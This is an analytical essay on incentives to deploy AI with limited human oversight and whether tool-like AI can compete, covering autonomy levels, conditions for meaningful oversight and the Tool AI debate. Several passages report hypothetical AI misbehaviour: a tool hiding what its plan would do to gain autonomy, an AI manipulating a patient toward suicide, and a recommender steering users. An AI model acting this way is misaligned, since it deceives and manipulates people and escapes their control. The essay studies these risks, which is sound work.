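# Incentives for deploying AI with limited human oversight, and whether tool-like AI can compete

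## Tools, agents and human oversight: the terms and the question

Human oversight means people's actual ability to monitor, correct, stop or reverse what an AI system does. Companies, governments and armed forces now let AI systems carry out more and more decisions with less oversight. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write that systems which pursue complex goals with limited human oversight have entered the mainstream. Businesses use them to produce software and run commercial activities, and individuals use them for everyday errands.

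People disagree about why organisations deploy AI with limited human oversight. Some think executives, ministers and generals chose to do so and could have chosen otherwise. Others point to habit and convenience, or to competition that leaves organisations no alternative. This disagreement matters for a second dispute, over proposals (the first dates from 2012) to build AI that stays closer to a tool. A good enough tool-like product might win back organisations that chose low oversight freely. But if competition forced them into it, a safer design will probably lose unless the terms change for every competitor at once.

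### One model, three arrangements

Take a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, and an insurer with a claim for €3,000 of water damage.

In the first arrangement, the model reads the claim form, the plumber's invoice and the policy, then drafts an assessment that the policy covers burst pipes, the invoice looks high and the insurer should pay €2,600. A clerk reads the draft, checks what seems worth checking, decides on a sum and makes the payment. In the second, the insurer connects the model to its payment software. The model prepares an order for €2,600, and the clerk approves or rejects it. In the third, the model sends the money and records the payment in a log that someone may read later.

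The insurer has kept the same model throughout and changed only which software the model can operate and whether a person has to act before the money is transferred.

Tool AI, or tool-like AI, informs or assists a person who decides and acts, and does not pursue goals of its own in the world. The drafted assessment fits that description. An AI agent is given a goal and carries out many steps towards it on its own, using software or machines. Pay-and-log is a very small agent. The two-button arrangement is harder to classify. Formally the clerk still decides, but the model has already picked the sum, so the clerk's job is now to veto a judgement rather than form one.

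Real agents take many more steps than this. Gardhouse and her co-authors describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude worked out which drinks the staff wanted, found suppliers and set prices. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and the machine lost money over the month. A tool would have suggested a price list and left a person to run the machine.

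These definitions are not universal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard meaning of "agent" in the research literature, and the leading companies also define it differently. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by control over the steps, with the model directing its own process and its own use of software. Pay-and-log meets both definitions, but a payment order that waits for a clerk may or may not. Developers also use "tool" to mean a function that an agent can call, such as a web search or a payment system. So when Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, it is describing the opposite of Tool AI.

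### Five levels of autonomy

Since the label settles so little, it helps to ask how much a system does without a person deciding or approving. That is its autonomy, and it comes in degrees. Engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of companies' in-house agents, traces such scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation.

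The scheme bases its own ratings on five levels proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Each level is named after the user's remaining role. To compare the levels, the essay applies each one to the same imagined request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

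| Level and user's role | What the user does | The report example | Systems at this level, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; calls on the agent for help and approves its suggestions before it acts | The user searches and picks datasets; the agent suggests queries, summarises and completes code | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; edits the agent's output and can take over at any point | The user hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis | OpenAI Operator |
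| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent plans and writes, and asks which literature to pursue | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent hits an obstacle, lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The agent chooses the datasets and asks for a login and a yes to the format | Devin, Manus |
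| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log; can press an emergency off switch and nothing else | The agent delivers a finished report | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

On this scale the insurer's drafting assistant is at level 1, the order awaiting approval at level 4 and pay-and-log at level 5. The step from level 3 to level 4 seems to matter most for oversight, because a consultant still shapes the plan while an approver sees only the items the agent submits. Feng and colleagues worry that users will rubber-stamp those items, and later evidence suggests that many do. They also worry that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are important enough to need approval.

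The essay's central claim is that autonomy can be a "deliberate design decision", separate from capability, which is how well the system performs. A developer can make a very able agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on simple, well-defined jobs. Autonomy is also separate from what Feng and colleagues call agency, roughly the range of things a system is able to do. An agent with access only to a calculator could run all night unsupervised, so it would have high autonomy but very little agency. The insurer can therefore limit its system's agency by capping automatic payments at €500, or reduce its autonomy by bringing back the clerk.

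If the claim holds, better technology alone cannot explain why people check less, because someone also changed a setting or left one unchanged.

Autonomy may be a design decision, but the designer may not make it alone. Anthropic studied records of how customers use its agents and concluded that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The developer sets a default, users loosen it as they come to trust the system, and the model sometimes stops to ask a question. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also doesn't cleanly separate autonomy from capability. Testers would run an agent on a task without help, then add user involvement round by round until it reached a set success rate. The involvement it needed would determine its autonomy level. But an agent could fail the first round either because its makers built it to wait for approval or because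 it is not very capable, and the test would give it a low level in both cases.

In this framework, the "user" can also be another AI system. When Anthropic repeated its vending-machine experiment, it added a second AI agent as "CEO". A shopkeeper agent that reports to an AI CEO might score as only moderately autonomous even if no human is involved in its decisions.

### In, on and out of the loop

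Policy documents more often use the term "loop", meaning the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is ready to intervene.

The US military's definitions are similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on the weapon's sophistication. A guided missile that steers itself to its target still counts as "in the loop" if an operator selected that target. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is "on the loop" if an operator can monitor and stop it, and "out of the loop" if it needs no further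 human intervention once activated.

These terms are useful but easy to abuse. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping them in *The End of the Loop*, points out that the label depends on where one draws the loop. For example, adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates to keep a car's distance from the one ahead. If the loop covers driving the car, the driver is in it, because they steer and decide when to switch the system on. If it covers only speed and distance, the driver is on the loop, watching. The insurer's label can change in the same way. If the loop covers a single payment, pay-and-log leaves everyone out of it. If it covers a whole month, in which a manager sets the payout rules and looks over the totals, the company could make the technically true but misleading claim that it has a human in the loop.

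DiNapoli also complains that the terms set no minimum for how much the person has to contribute. Human Rights Watch had faced this problem in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, and counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively absent.

### When a person's presence amounts to oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for a sufficient contribution, and the clerk with the two buttons could fail any of them.

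The clerk needs causal power, meaning that pressing "reject" must change what happens. If the software resubmits the same order a minute later, the clerk has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The clerk also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a bad payment and what to do about it. A screen showing the sum without the invoice does not provide this. The clerk needs self-control too, which includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Reviewing four hundred near-identical payment orders in a shift might have the same effect. Finally, the clerk needs fitting intentions, which here means wanting to catch errors, and a bonus for files closed weakens that motivation.

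*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives real examples of the first two failures. In 2020, the UK exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades. It had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The other example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled to override an automatic control system that they had little training on and whose workings they could not see. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The EDPS adds that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs off on it.

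European data protection law takes a similar approach. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, prefer to judge oversight by its results, meaning whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn against designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Results are the better measure in principle, but the reviewer's working conditions are probably easier to check for an outsider trying to work out whether an organisation has reduced its oversight. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making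 (ADM)* (2026) lists many of these conditions, including whether operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, whether they have a maximum workload per shift, and whether anyone records and analyses overrides or plants false anomalies to see if operators notice.

Requiring approval before every action is not necessarily the best form of oversight. Anthropic argues that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that compulsory approval of each step would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning seems right up to a point. An alert supervisor who can freeze payments and recover the money may well catch more problems than an exhausted clerk who has to approve each payment. The argument is weaker when an action happens quickly and nobody can undo it.

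### Turning "deliberate choice" into something one can check

Almost any reduction in oversight involves some human decision somewhere, so "people chose this" is trivially true unless it means something more specific. Three questions make it testable:

1. Was there an identifiable decision-maker, a person or body that settled how much oversight to keep and had the authority to settle it differently?
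2. Did that decision-maker know of an option with more oversight, and was it available?
3. Could the actor have afforded that option, given what its rivals did?

Minutes, contracts, regulations and default settings can often answer the first question. But responsibility for an agent tends to be spread across several parties. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, in which one company develops the model, another builds a product on it and a third deploys that product. At the insurer, the team leader who raised the limit for automatic payments might also share responsibility.

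The answer to the second question depends heavily on the claim that autonomy is a design decision. If that claim is correct, a version of the same system with more checking was nearly always technically possible. But if the insurer's supplier sells only the pay-and-log version, the insurer may not have had that option, and the inquiry should move to the supplier.

The third question is the hardest, because "afford" has no natural cut-off. Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it keeps oversight that its rivals drop. Suppose that clerks add €8 to the cost of each claim and other insurers have stopped using them. An insurer that would earn slightly less by keeping its clerks has a choice, while one that would go out of business has little or none. People can reasonably disagree about the cases in between, and companies can use competition as an excuse. According to the Congressional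 Research Service, senior US defence officials have stated that the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Testing a statement like that would require knowing what the rivals were doing and what the country would have lost by holding back.

The answers sort cases into three categories. A reduction in oversight is **chosen** if all three answers are yes. It is **forced by competition** if someone made the decision and knew of an alternative with more oversight but could not have afforded it. It is **drifted into** if many small steps added up to a large transfer of decisions to AI and no one decided on the transfer as a whole, or no one had considered keeping more oversight. The category depends on whose decision one examines. Competition may force each insurer to drop its clerks, while a regulator that could require all insurers to keep them still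 has a choice.

A single case can also mix the categories. Suppose the insurer's board rejects a drafting-only version of the system to save money, and buys one that requires a clerk to approve every payment above €200. The board chose this arrangement. Over the next two years, team leaders raise the limit for automatic payment to €500 and then to €2,000, each time to clear a backlog, and nobody asks whether the company wants most of its claims settled without a clerk. Then a rival starts paying within minutes, customers begin to leave, and the board abolishes clerk approval. Whether competition forced that last step depends on how many customers were leaving and whether hiring a few more clerks could have kept them.

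## 2012–2019: The first tool AI proposals and the argument that tools become agents

Tool AI entered the debate about advanced AI through a charity review. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small research group. The institute expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It also expected an AGI to maximise some measure of success, its "utility function", so it wanted to work out beforehand which measure would be good for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's theory, because a small error could be fatal and nobody could run an experiment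 first. He thought the institute had overlooked tool AI, which he considered safer.

### A program that shows its answer and stops

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. In his view, the program isn't maximising anything that depends on whether the driver follows the route, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone.

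In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and some high-scoring alternatives, while an agent carries it out. In most modern software, a programmer can separate the calculating from the acting and leave out the acting, as the insurer did when it had its model draft an assessment and left the payment to a clerk.

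Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he thought people could inspect its reasoning and test its proposals before acting on them. He also thought tools should be the "default picture" of AGI, since nearly all the software he knew of could run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM program that had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just list its top answers with a score for each.

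One of several objections he had already heard was that a tool would have to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool could propose what to collect and people could review the proposal. He added that developers could skip particular steps of human review once it was clear that things worked as intended. The original case for Tool AI therefore already included a procedure for reducing oversight, which is sensible engineering but can also start a drift away from human control.

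Others had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun rival teams. He didn't deny it, but replied that such a programmer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would hardly slow down to apply the institute's theory either. He thought the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He treated the race as the choice of a few reckless people, and did not address a market in which fairly careful firms each drop a check because their competitors have.

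### Whether a person can judge the plan

A few weeks later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue's full explanation for recommending a pawn move, for example, would be a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. Similarly, if an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. They would have to take the answer on faith, without what Sterz and colleagues later called epistemic access.

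If developers required plans that people find understandable, the program would have to choose among explanations by their effect on the reader, which would bring back the incentive to influence people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

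In the comments, Karnofsky proposed avoiding this by having the program print its plan using a fixed procedure that nobody had optimised for its effect on readers. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that any action has far too many consequences to list, so something has to select the ones that people care about. For example, two plans might both rescue his grandmother from a burning house, but one of them might destroy her music collection. A program with no information that people value music may leave this difference out of its output.

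Karnofsky pointed out that he couldn't follow the calculations inside Google Maps either, yet he could get what he needed from the route display. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could usefully explain its output. They didn't settle the point. Karnofsky seems right about software whose answers a user can easily try out, such as a route to work. A good display helps much less when a plan's effects appear late and nobody can undo them.

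Yudkowsky argued more convincingly that tools are not the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without it. People notice the small part of software that interacts with them and overlook the rest. In his view, developers weigh the benefits of asking a person against the drawbacks, and more often than not decide against asking. But most of his examples involve a narrow range of actions, where a person would have little to add, so they are weaker evidence about decisions such as whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe.

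Karnofsky later changed his mind about the risks. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the tool–agent distinction was likely one of them. He changed that view as he got to know the field better.

### When the best plan uses the AI itself

Suppose that a tool does give honest, readable advice. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argued that the advice would often be to stop using it as a tool:

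1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal.
2. The plan has to stay within that person's resources, such as money, energy and social power.
3. The best plans use those resources most effectively.
4. One of the resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has.
5. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The more capable the AI, the better this plan becomes.

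A manager at the insurer might ask the drafting model for the cheapest way to settle ten thousand claims a month. A good answer could well be to connect the model to the payment software, and a human consultant might recommend the same thing.

The conversion need not be explicit. According to Armstrong, a complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into an agent. Or it might have people consult the AI often and always follow its advice, which would leave them in much the same position as the clerk with two buttons.

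One reader objected that a system able to plan its own conversion must already be an agent. This is wrong under Karnofsky's definition, because a tool can recommend a plan and leave people to carry it out. The objection has more force against Armstrong's further claim that the tool might be motivated to hide what its plan would do. A program with that motive already has a goal concerning what people do, so it was never a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Without the motive, Armstrong can still argue that a competent tool will often recommend giving itself more autonomy, though its owner can refuse.

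Other readers suggested giving the tool only finite tasks, such as "do this and stop". Armstrong answered that an AI told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest turning itself into an agent. Another commenter doubted that such a plan would be disguised. The commenter argued that an AI asked how to cure cancer might openly recommend lifting its restrictions, but would rank a roundabout genetic scheme with the same hidden result lower because it is less efficient. That seems right for a program that scores plans only by how well they reach the stated goal. Armstrong was confident only about a toy case, in which one specifies a tool design and an agent design and the tool's top plan is to become the agent. He said that applying this to real systems was a much longer project.

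A reader of the same post raised a simpler possibility that requires no clever plan from the AI. People might gradually make a tool more of an agent because each addition seems like a good idea at the time.

### What a human step costs

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explained why each addition would seem like a good idea. The "want" in the title is figurative, and Gwern argued that the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from customers and competition. The essay has been updated several times since 2016.

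The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a human step takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading system's delay, so better software can at most double the system's speed.

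The gain from removing the person also grows as the AI improves, which makes keeping the person harder to justify. Say the insurer's model and its clerk each spend five minutes on a claim. Removing the clerk makes the process twice as fast. If a new model needs only thirty seconds and the clerk still needs five minutes, removing the clerk makes the process eleven times as fast.

Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team, as a case where the human contribution shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people, often not grandmasters, picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including misclicks. Human players then limited themselves to preparing openings. Gwern expects the same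 in other fields, as supervisors lose their skills and begin to introduce more errors than they correct.

Gwern also thinks customers want results more than advice. They want to reach their destination without driving there, and they would rather have the profit than a tip about which stock to buy. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. But the pressure to adopt them remains, and Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools.

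The strength of this pressure depends on the business. Amdahl's law limits how quickly an insurer can process one claim, but an insurer with a backlog can process more claims at once by hiring more clerks, as long as it can pay them. Few customers would leave over a five-minute wait, whereas a much shorter delay in high-frequency trading can lose the trade. A trading firm can also restrict a system without slowing it down. Someone who works in the industry remarked in an online discussion of tools and agents that trading programs are among the most autonomous in use, but that firms tightly constrain which actions they can take. Such a program has high autonomy and little agency, in the terms that Feng and colleagues use.

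Chess is an unusually favourable example for Gwern, too. The programs became better than any person at the whole task, the rules define success exactly, and a blunder hurts only the team that makes it. But an insurer that wrongly rejects a claim shifts much of the cost to the customer. Because of this outside harm, a firm may find it profitable to remove the clerk while the clerk is still preventing more damage than the wages cost. So competition could favour agents, as Gwern predicts, well before they are better for everyone affected.

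### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. If so, a buyer who cares only about good advice would still end up with an agent.

Gwern starts with a short proof that the best agent can always match the best tool, and can beat it wherever acting helps. The reason is that an agent can choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof also compares only the best possible performance, so it gives a buyer little reason to trust that a particular agent won't act when it shouldn't.

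Most of the evidence concerns choices a system makes while it computes or learns. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, perform better when they can focus on the relevant parts of an input and spend longer on hard problems. They also learn faster when an algorithm selects their training examples or tunes their design.

Active learning, in which a program picks the examples to be labelled, shows how large the gain can be. Suppose that every claim below some unknown sum is routine, every claim above it needs an expert, and a program has to locate the boundary to within a fraction ε of the range. With randomly chosen examples, the number of labels it needs is proportional to 1/ε. If it can choose, it gets a label for the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeats, so the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand,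 that is about ten labels instead of on the order of a thousand. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and real problems rarely have such a clear boundary.

Some skills seem to require trial and error. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a program trained only on it would have none to imitate. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained.

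This is good evidence that choosing helps learning, but "action" covers very different things. A network that gives some words in a claim form more weight has not done anything to the policyholder, and neither has a program that selects its next training example. Tool AI, as defined earlier, can do both. Only the examples where a system learns by acting on its surroundings bear directly on the dispute, and even then the learning can happen before deployment. AlphaGo learned by playing, and its owner could still use it to suggest moves to a person. Gwern has shown that developers may need agent-like training to make the best tools, but it doesn't follow that the finished product has to act by itself.

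However, training can give a product goals that its interface doesn't reveal. Gwern describes how YouTube went from predicting which video a user would watch next to training its recommender on the later effects of its recommendations. According to the work's lead author, who also spoke of leading users "toward a different state", the change brought the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The viewer still clicks on every video, so a person formally remains in the loop, but the system now selects suggestions partly for their effect on that person.

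Gwern suspects that even Google Maps is a "secret agent". Google presumably tests variations to increase use and advertising revenue, and the many drivers who follow its directions change the traffic it predicts. This is a very loose use of "agent", since Google's staff set those targets, but the example shows that a product that displays advice is not necessarily a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

### Bounded services in place of one agent

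Nick Bostrom raised another objection to tool AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a modern economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, so there would be great demand for one general system that could learn new tasks by itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed another way to cover these tasks, which he called Comprehensive AI Services.

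In this model, general ability belongs to a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Translation is his main example. A translation system may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text, returns another and then stops. That knowledge doesn't give it a reason to change the world. When a new need arises, other services develop and test a system to meet it, so no single system has to rewrite itself or be able to do everything.

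Drexler also separates development from use. Self-driving cars can send in millions of miles of experience a day, and a central process can use it to train the next version while the version on the road stays fixed and testable. This is a fairly good answer to Gwern's learning argument, because people can benefit from learning through action without using a product that keeps changing itself.

The two appear to disagree sharply about incentives. Drexler considers the incentives to build risky, self-transforming agents "remarkably small", since a firm could use the same technology to offer services more easily. He thinks effective human oversight adds value in design work because clients want products that do what they intended. He also argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions. But he calls agents "a class of service-providing products", and his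 model has room for many with limited jobs. Both could be right if firms sell millions of narrow agents and nobody wants one that remakes itself. That outcome would avoid the disaster the Singularity Institute feared, but it would still leave clerks with much less to decide.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, took the ideas seriously but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. A common worry about the model is that people will join the services into agents. The insurer could buy one service that reads claims, another that interprets policies and a third that issues payments, then add a coordinator that passes each result along. Each service is bounded, but together they amount to pay-and-log. Coordinating other services counts as a service in Drexler's scheme, and he wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study. One commenter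 saw a motive for going further, because a person who wants more money would value an agent that can earn it with hardly any supervision. Dividing the work into bounded tasks doesn't ensure human oversight, because whoever assembles the services decides whether a person reviews what passes between them.

### What developers built after 2020

The first large language models fitted Karnofsky's view better than his critics'. Developers trained them mainly to predict text from a fixed collection, and the models answered a prompt and then stopped. West (2023) asked who had been right in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, and one participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since the models were far more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". The fact that models learned so much from prediction alone counts against Gwern's learning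 argument, though Gwern noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could already imitate agents because it had learned from text. In 2023, Drexler wrote that his abstract model in *Reframing Superintelligence* still fitted well, but admitted that he had expected specialised systems rather than one general technology that provided many services. He also thought general agents looked easier to build than he had expected and would probably arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant in West's discussion, expected agents by default unless developers coordinated to avoid them, and said he would have been very wrong if leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years. Companies took less than five years to turn their chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks. They did so without the tool itself having to recommend the change, which was the route Armstrong had described. According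 to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, companies are making AI agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up best as a forecast of what companies would build, but it doesn't show how much human checking their customers could have kept while staying competitive.

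## 2020–2026: What a business gains and loses by removing human review

How much human review a company can afford to keep depends on what each check costs and what losses it prevents. Reviewers catch some mistakes that would have cost the company more than the review did, although Gwern treated reviewers mainly as a source of delay.

### When review pays

Suppose an American insurer uses AI to settle claims, and a clerk can check each decision before the insurer pays. Let *p* be the share of claims that the AI gets wrong and *d* the share of those errors that the clerk catches. An error costs the insurer *F* and other people *E* (the outside harm). Checking one claim costs *h* (the verification cost).

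Without the clerk, the insurer expects to lose *pF* on each claim. With the clerk, it pays *h* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*F* through the errors that the clerk misses. Review pays the insurer if the second total is smaller:

h + p(1 − d)F < pF, which simplifies to p·d·F > h

For society as a whole, the outside harm counts too, so review is worth having if p·d·(F + E) > h.

Say the AI gets 1% of claims wrong and the clerk catches 60% of those errors. An error costs the insurer $300 in reopened files and complaints. It costs other people $700, mostly policyholders who pay for repairs their policy covered. Each check costs $4.

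The clerk then prevents six errors in every thousand claims, which is worth $1.80 a claim to the insurer and $6 a claim to society. If the insurer drops the clerk, it saves a net $2.20 a claim, but other people lose $4.20, so society is $2 a claim worse off.

The insurer can reach this decision even if it judges its software accurately. Training the clerk wouldn't change the decision, since even a reviewer who caught every error would save the insurer only $3 a claim. The insurer would keep the clerk if a check cost less than $1.80, or if an error cost the insurer more than about $667, for instance because the law made it pay for more of the harm to others.

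### What happens to a rival that keeps its clerks

If every insurer reviews every claim and earns $2 of profit on each, one of them can drop review, pass the whole $2.20 saving on to its customers, and undercut the others while still earning $2 a claim. A rival that matches the new price but keeps its clerks loses 20 cents a claim. Competition therefore forces the rival to drop review too, even though the first insurer did so by choice.

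This depends on prices falling by nearly the full saving. If they fall by only $1, the rival still earns $1 a claim and can keep its clerks if its owners accept a lower profit.

What a business loses by removing human review also depends on what customers can see. If policyholders bear the extra $4.20 of harm, they should be willing to pay $2.20 more for an insurer that reviews claims. But although they can compare premiums in minutes, they can hardly compare error rates. In some businesses the person harmed, such as a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's screening software, isn't even a customer.

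### Better models and worse reviewers

The answer changes as the AI improves or the clerk gets worse:

| Case | Worth of review to the firm | Worth of review to society | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $1.80 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| AI makes half as many errors (p = 0.5%) | $0.90 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Clerk catches fewer errors (d = 0.2) | $0.60 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Both | $0.30 | $1.00 | $4.00 |

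If the AI makes half as many errors, review costs society more than the errors it prevents would, and the insurer is right to drop it. But the insurer will want to drop it sooner than it should. With a clerk who catches 60% of errors, review is worth its cost to society until the error rate falls below about 0.67%, but the insurer will want to stop at 2.2%.

If the clerk catches only 20% of errors, review again isn't worth its cost, but in this case the AI is as unreliable as before and most of its errors get through. A lighter workload or a better screen might restore the clerk's performance. Raising the catch rate back to 60% would be worth $4 a claim to society but only $1.20 to the insurer, so the insurer may not do it. Evidence on how people approve AI agents' actions suggests that low catch rates are common.

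Reviewers can also make decisions worse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Zhong in which each person or machine in a chain may correct an error or introduce a new one. In this model, whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. If the insurer's clerk wrongly changes one correct decision in 200, the new errors cancel most of the benefit, and review is worth only about $1.05 a claim to society. Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than people and AI together.

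However, the insurer can choose to review only some claims. Suppose it can pick out a tenth of claims that contain half of the errors, perhaps because they are unusually large. The AI gets 5% of those claims wrong, so reviewing each one is worth $9 to the insurer, more than the $4 it costs. Reviewing each remaining claim is worth $1 to the insurer and $3.33 to society, both less than the cost. In this case, an insurer that considers only its own interests reviews exactly the claims that are worth reviewing for society.

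Random checks can also save more than they cost. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI errors may be more correlated than human ones, because many copies of the same agent make the same mistake. If all of the insurer's errors come from one policy clause that the AI misreads, then at 10,000 claims a month they cost the insurer $30,000 a month until someone notices. Checking 200 random claims costs $800 and gives the clerk about a 70% chance of catching at least one error. A competent firm should therefore keep some human review out of self-interest, even if it stops checking routine cases one by one.

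### Does the tax system favour machines?

Most of the $4 is the clerk's wage, and taxes are part of what a wage costs. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argued that the United States taxes labour too heavily and capital too lightly, which leads firms to automate more than is good for society.

Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of the conference draft, gives an effective tax rate of more than 28.5% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. The rate on equipment and software is low largely because laws passed between 2002 and 2017 let firms deduct much of a machine's price immediately instead of over its useful life. In the draft's model, the best rates would be 9% on labour and 22% on capital. At the existing rates, the tax saving may lead a firm to replace a worker with a machine that is otherwise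 barely better, or slightly worse.

The draft estimated that removing the bias would raise employment by 6.5% and labour's share of income by 1.1 percentage points. In the published version, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that moving to the best taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share by 0.78 points. These effects are still large, but the drop suggests that the estimates are sensitive to the details of the model.

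Suppose taxes take 28.5% of the $4 the insurer pays for each check, so the clerk receives $2.86. If the government abolished those taxes and the whole saving went to the insurer, a check would cost $2.86. The insurer would still drop review, because a check is worth only $1.80 to the firm. Abolishing the taxes would change an employer's decision only if a check were worth between $2.86 and $4 to it.

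Congress restored the tax advantage for machines in 2025, after it had begun to shrink. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the share of a new investment's return that is paid in tax. For corporations, the 2025 law reduced this from 10.8% to 3.3% for equipment and from 20.2% to 1.8% for off-the-shelf software. The rate for research and development, which was already negative (a subsidy), fell from −28.5% to −47.2%. The rate on "firm-specific human capital", which includes staff training, is also 1.8%, so the law hardly favours buying software over training people. The Congressional Research Service expects the faster deductions to raise business investment by only about 1.4%.

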